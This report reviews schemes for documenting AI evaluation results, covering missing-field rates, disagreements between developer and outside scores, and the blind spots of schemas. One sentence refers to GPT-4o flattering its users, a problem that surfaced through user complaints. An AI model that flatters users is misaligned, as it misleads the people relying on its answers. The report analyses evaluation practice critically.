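Two scores get a flag if they differ by more than five points on a scale from 0 to 100, so 70 and 76 are flagged but 70 and 74 aren't. The team acknowledges that this threshold doesn't account for chance. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a large pool of questions, and two testers each draw 50 at random. Their scores will differ by more than five points over half the time, even if neither tester makes a mistake. With 5,000 questions each, the scores would almost never differ that much.

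The site has a research view that lists the missing settings and a summary view for readers without technical training. In the summary view, a missing setting may appear as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The site gives no grades or pass marks.

### What the records contained in June 2026

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Of roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. Both of the fields that every test needed were missing from more than 90% of the combinations. The plan and the limits were always missing for tests of AI agents.

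In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in on average, and the developers' had 0.0%.

These figures describe what reached the database, which isn't always what the developer published. Many results come from leaderboards. If a developer stated the temperature in a system card but a leaderboard copied only the score, the field would be blank. Such omissions probably contribute to the exact zero across 180 cases, because outsiders more often use standard harnesses whose logs contain the settings. The finding still fairly describes the information available to someone comparing public scores, but it is weaker evidence that developers refuse to state their settings.

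The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled, or about 3 of 28, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a machine-drafted description. In the paper's worked example for GPT-5, benchmarks with a description scored 93% and the others scored 11%. The median therefore falls among benchmarks that the drafting program hadn't covered. If the program had produced equally full descriptions for just over a hundred more, the median could have risen to around 90% without any benchmark's creators adding documentation.

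Most pairs of model and benchmark (98.2%) had a score from only one party. Outside checks were rarest on benchmarks for AI agents, where they might matter a good deal. The developer was the only source of results for 15.1% of the pairs on those benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. But the low figure for safety benchmarks doesn't mean that outsiders have checked the tests behind release decisions, because those tests are often private.

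When several parties reported a score, they often disagreed. Of 181 groups of results that the team could compare across organisations, 94 differed by more than the 5% threshold, though the share is only 7.2% if we count every pair with more than one reporter. On a harder version of MMLU, for example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. They may have tested different models, because Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes.

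The headline number also depends on what counts as a missing field. The EvalEval Coalition runs the site, and its *Signal definitions* now lists eight setup items in place of the few basic fields: decoding settings (such as temperature), reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. Some apply only to certain kinds of test, and any one of several fields can satisfy an item. According to the Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of about 135,000 results are now missing at least one item. The drop from 96.5% doesn't show that reporting improved, because the definition and the collection of results both changed.

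The EvalEval Coalition's guide for policymakers says that only about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation. That fits the June definition, while the other page implies 22%. One of the two pages was probably not updated after the system changed, which can happen even when documentation specialists maintain them.

### Does a new field get filled?

Richer schemas are worthwhile if people fill in the new fields, the entries are true, readers use them, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

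The empty fields are evidence against the first claim. In Every Eval Ever, with each of the 31 source formats weighted equally, temperature and maximum answer length were each filled in for an average of 23% of records, and the service that ran the model for 27%. With every row weighted equally, the service was unknown or missing in 98% of rows. Evaluation Cards added a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained and another for a link to a plan published before the test. Both were empty for every benchmark in June, though they were new and voluntary.

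However, most developers in the database had never received the form; somebody else had collected their results. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index team questioned companies directly, some disclosed new facts. So although the blanks show that adding a field to a public database isn't enough, asking companies directly may still work.

Software can also fill in fields. Environmental impact sections on Hugging Face mostly came from tools that wrote them automatically, and an evaluation harness can likewise record the sampling temperature. But software can't record why a team thought a risk was too small to test. So the first claim seems right for settings that software already records, plausible for questions put directly to a company, and doubtful for everything else.

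### Is the entry true?

A form can lead even careful authors to enter something they don't know. Dhar and colleagues filled in trial cards for three models from public documents. Their form has one column for "zero-shot" scores, obtained without worked examples in the prompt, and another for "alternative prompting". For Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0, they often couldn't tell which applied, so they put the scores in the second column. They explain this in the paper, but someone who sees only the card would think the scores came from alternative prompting. A third option, "unknown", would have prevented this misreading.

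An entry can also be true but too coarse. For OLMo 2, the developer gave one average safety score of 80.6 across six datasets. This fills in the field, but a reader can't tell whether the model did badly on toxicity or on something else.

Automatic checks catch few of these problems. Every Eval Ever's validation program checks new records for required fields, correct data types and duplicates, so a record passes even if the tester entered a temperature of 0.7 but used 1.0.

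Richer records make false entries easier to find afterwards, which is a better argument for them than any claim that people will fill them in correctly the first time. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project and compared the results answer by answer with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, each scored zero. In the rerun, the model gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. A table of scores alone would have suggested that Pythia couldn't do the task at all, but the saved answers revealed a fault in how someone had run it.

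### Do readers use it?

The 12 people Reuel and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the site. The policy head of a nonprofit said "it's huge" how much time it saves. But the team had recruited them through its own contacts, and liking a demonstration doesn't mean they would rely on the tool at work. At least one group, researchers, has already used data from Every Eval Ever to study how benchmarks become too easy.

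Nobody has yet shown that any of these forms changes a decision about buying, regulating or releasing a model. Dhar and colleagues write that the usefulness of their format is still unproven. They suggest a good experiment in which researchers would give people short and long versions of a card and see who can find the test conditions, recognise an unsupported claim and work out how to challenge it. It could also show whether a longer card makes readers miss more.

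### Is it worth the cost?

Fields that a program can fill cost very little to complete. Mamirov and his co-authors spent less than $3 in total to score 50 models' documents automatically. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so saving the results properly can pay for itself if even a few researchers reuse them.

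Documentation in prose takes more work to produce. Reuel and colleagues avoided a fill-in form because it would repeat work that developers already do for their cards, and because developers have been slow to adopt such forms. Some details are also dangerous to share. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) advises evaluators to describe their methods, the set-up they tested and the uncertainty in their results, but to withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or undermine the test.

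The case for more fields is therefore strong for test settings and saved answers, which take little effort to record and which researchers already use. It is unproven for fields that need a paragraph of judgement, since there is little evidence that people will fill them in well. Those fields may still be worth having because of how much is at stake when the information is missing.

### Every schema has blind spots

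A critic could accept all this and still object that any finite list leaves something out, and that people will tailor their documentation to whatever list they are given.

Evaluation Cards supports the objection. Under the June definition, a result for a reasoning model could pass the reproducibility check without stating how much reasoning the model used. The coalition has since added that item, but the eight items still don't include prompts, active safeguards or staff effort. The item for number of attempts applies only to agent tests, so a biology quiz could pass without stating whether the model had one try or ten. Information about leaked test questions can go in a free-text field, but it doesn't affect the completeness score.

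The common core's scoring list has 23 items in the text and 36 in the table, so even a short list tends to grow. Because the core is built from what developers already report, it will mostly leave out the information missing from current documentation. None of the 36 items covers elicitation effort, the reasons for a release, or use inside the company.

Developers may also write their documentation to satisfy the form. The site gives no grades, but the EvalEval Coalition's guide for developers describes a "DOCUMENTED" badge as the headline measure of their reporting and suggests treating a low number as "a backlog, not a verdict". That advice is sensible, but a busy team could also use it to decide which boxes to tick. Reuel and colleagues warn that companies may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it measures only the documentation. Mamirov and his co-authors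 concede that developers may concentrate on whatever earns the most points.

The proposals contain four remedies, and each helps with a different part of the problem.

An open section lets authors record facts that fit no field. Every Eval Ever has one for additional details, and EvalCards has one for footnotes. These entries are hard to compare automatically, but if many authors keep adding the same thing, the maintainers can make it a field. Facts that authors haven't thought of or would rather not mention will still go unrecorded.

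Sections written by outsiders help with those facts, but only if an outsider is available to write them. In all three trial EvalCards, the row for outside risk assessments is marked "N.A". Every Eval Ever accepts results from anyone, which works well for publicly available models and benchmarks but can't help with an unreleased model.

Linked incident reports can reveal a risk that nobody foresaw. If GPT-4o's documentation had linked to users' complaints, for example, later readers would have learned about the model's flattery. Such reports come only after the harm has occurred, but EvalCards' response timetable would at least make it harder for a developer to leave one unanswered.

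The easiest remedy is to leave a visible blank where information is missing. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* lists "Gaps are data" among its principles, along with a rule never to estimate a missing score. Readers who might otherwise take an omission as a sign of safety can then see that information is missing. They still can't see why, so the blank would be far more useful with a reason chosen from a short list, such as "withheld", "not measured" or "not applicable". This remedy only reveals gaps in fields that the template already includes.

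### Which gaps the proposals close

| Gap | Proposal that comes closest | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What a test measures, and whether its questions may have leaked | Eval Factsheets | How many of the questions were in a particular model's training data |
| How hard the testers tried | Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards, for settings and some attempts | Staff time, and the methods the testers tried and dropped |
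| Risks outside the listed categories | EvalCards, through outside assessments and flaw reports | Risks that the developer considered and chose not to test |
| The setting in which people use the model | Reward Reports, for effects on users and their feedback | The number of users, and contact with other companies' AI agents |
| Changes after release | Reward Reports, through the log of changes | A link from each change to the snapshot that customers get |
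| The reasoning behind a safety judgment | None of the six | The score that would have stopped the release, the objections, and who decided |

*SPHERE* (2025), an evaluation card for systems in which people and AI work together, would add a little information about the setting. Its five questions include who takes part in a test and when the test happens. The answers could show whether the testers resembled the real users, but not how many real users there are.

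The last row of the table is empty partly by design. Reuel and colleagues leave out decisions with no published trace, because a field for them would be hard to fill. They also don't judge whether a score is good enough, since that depends on the law and on how people will use the model. Both choices make sense for a database that a program compiles from public sources. But the developer has already decided that the score was good enough and could write down why.
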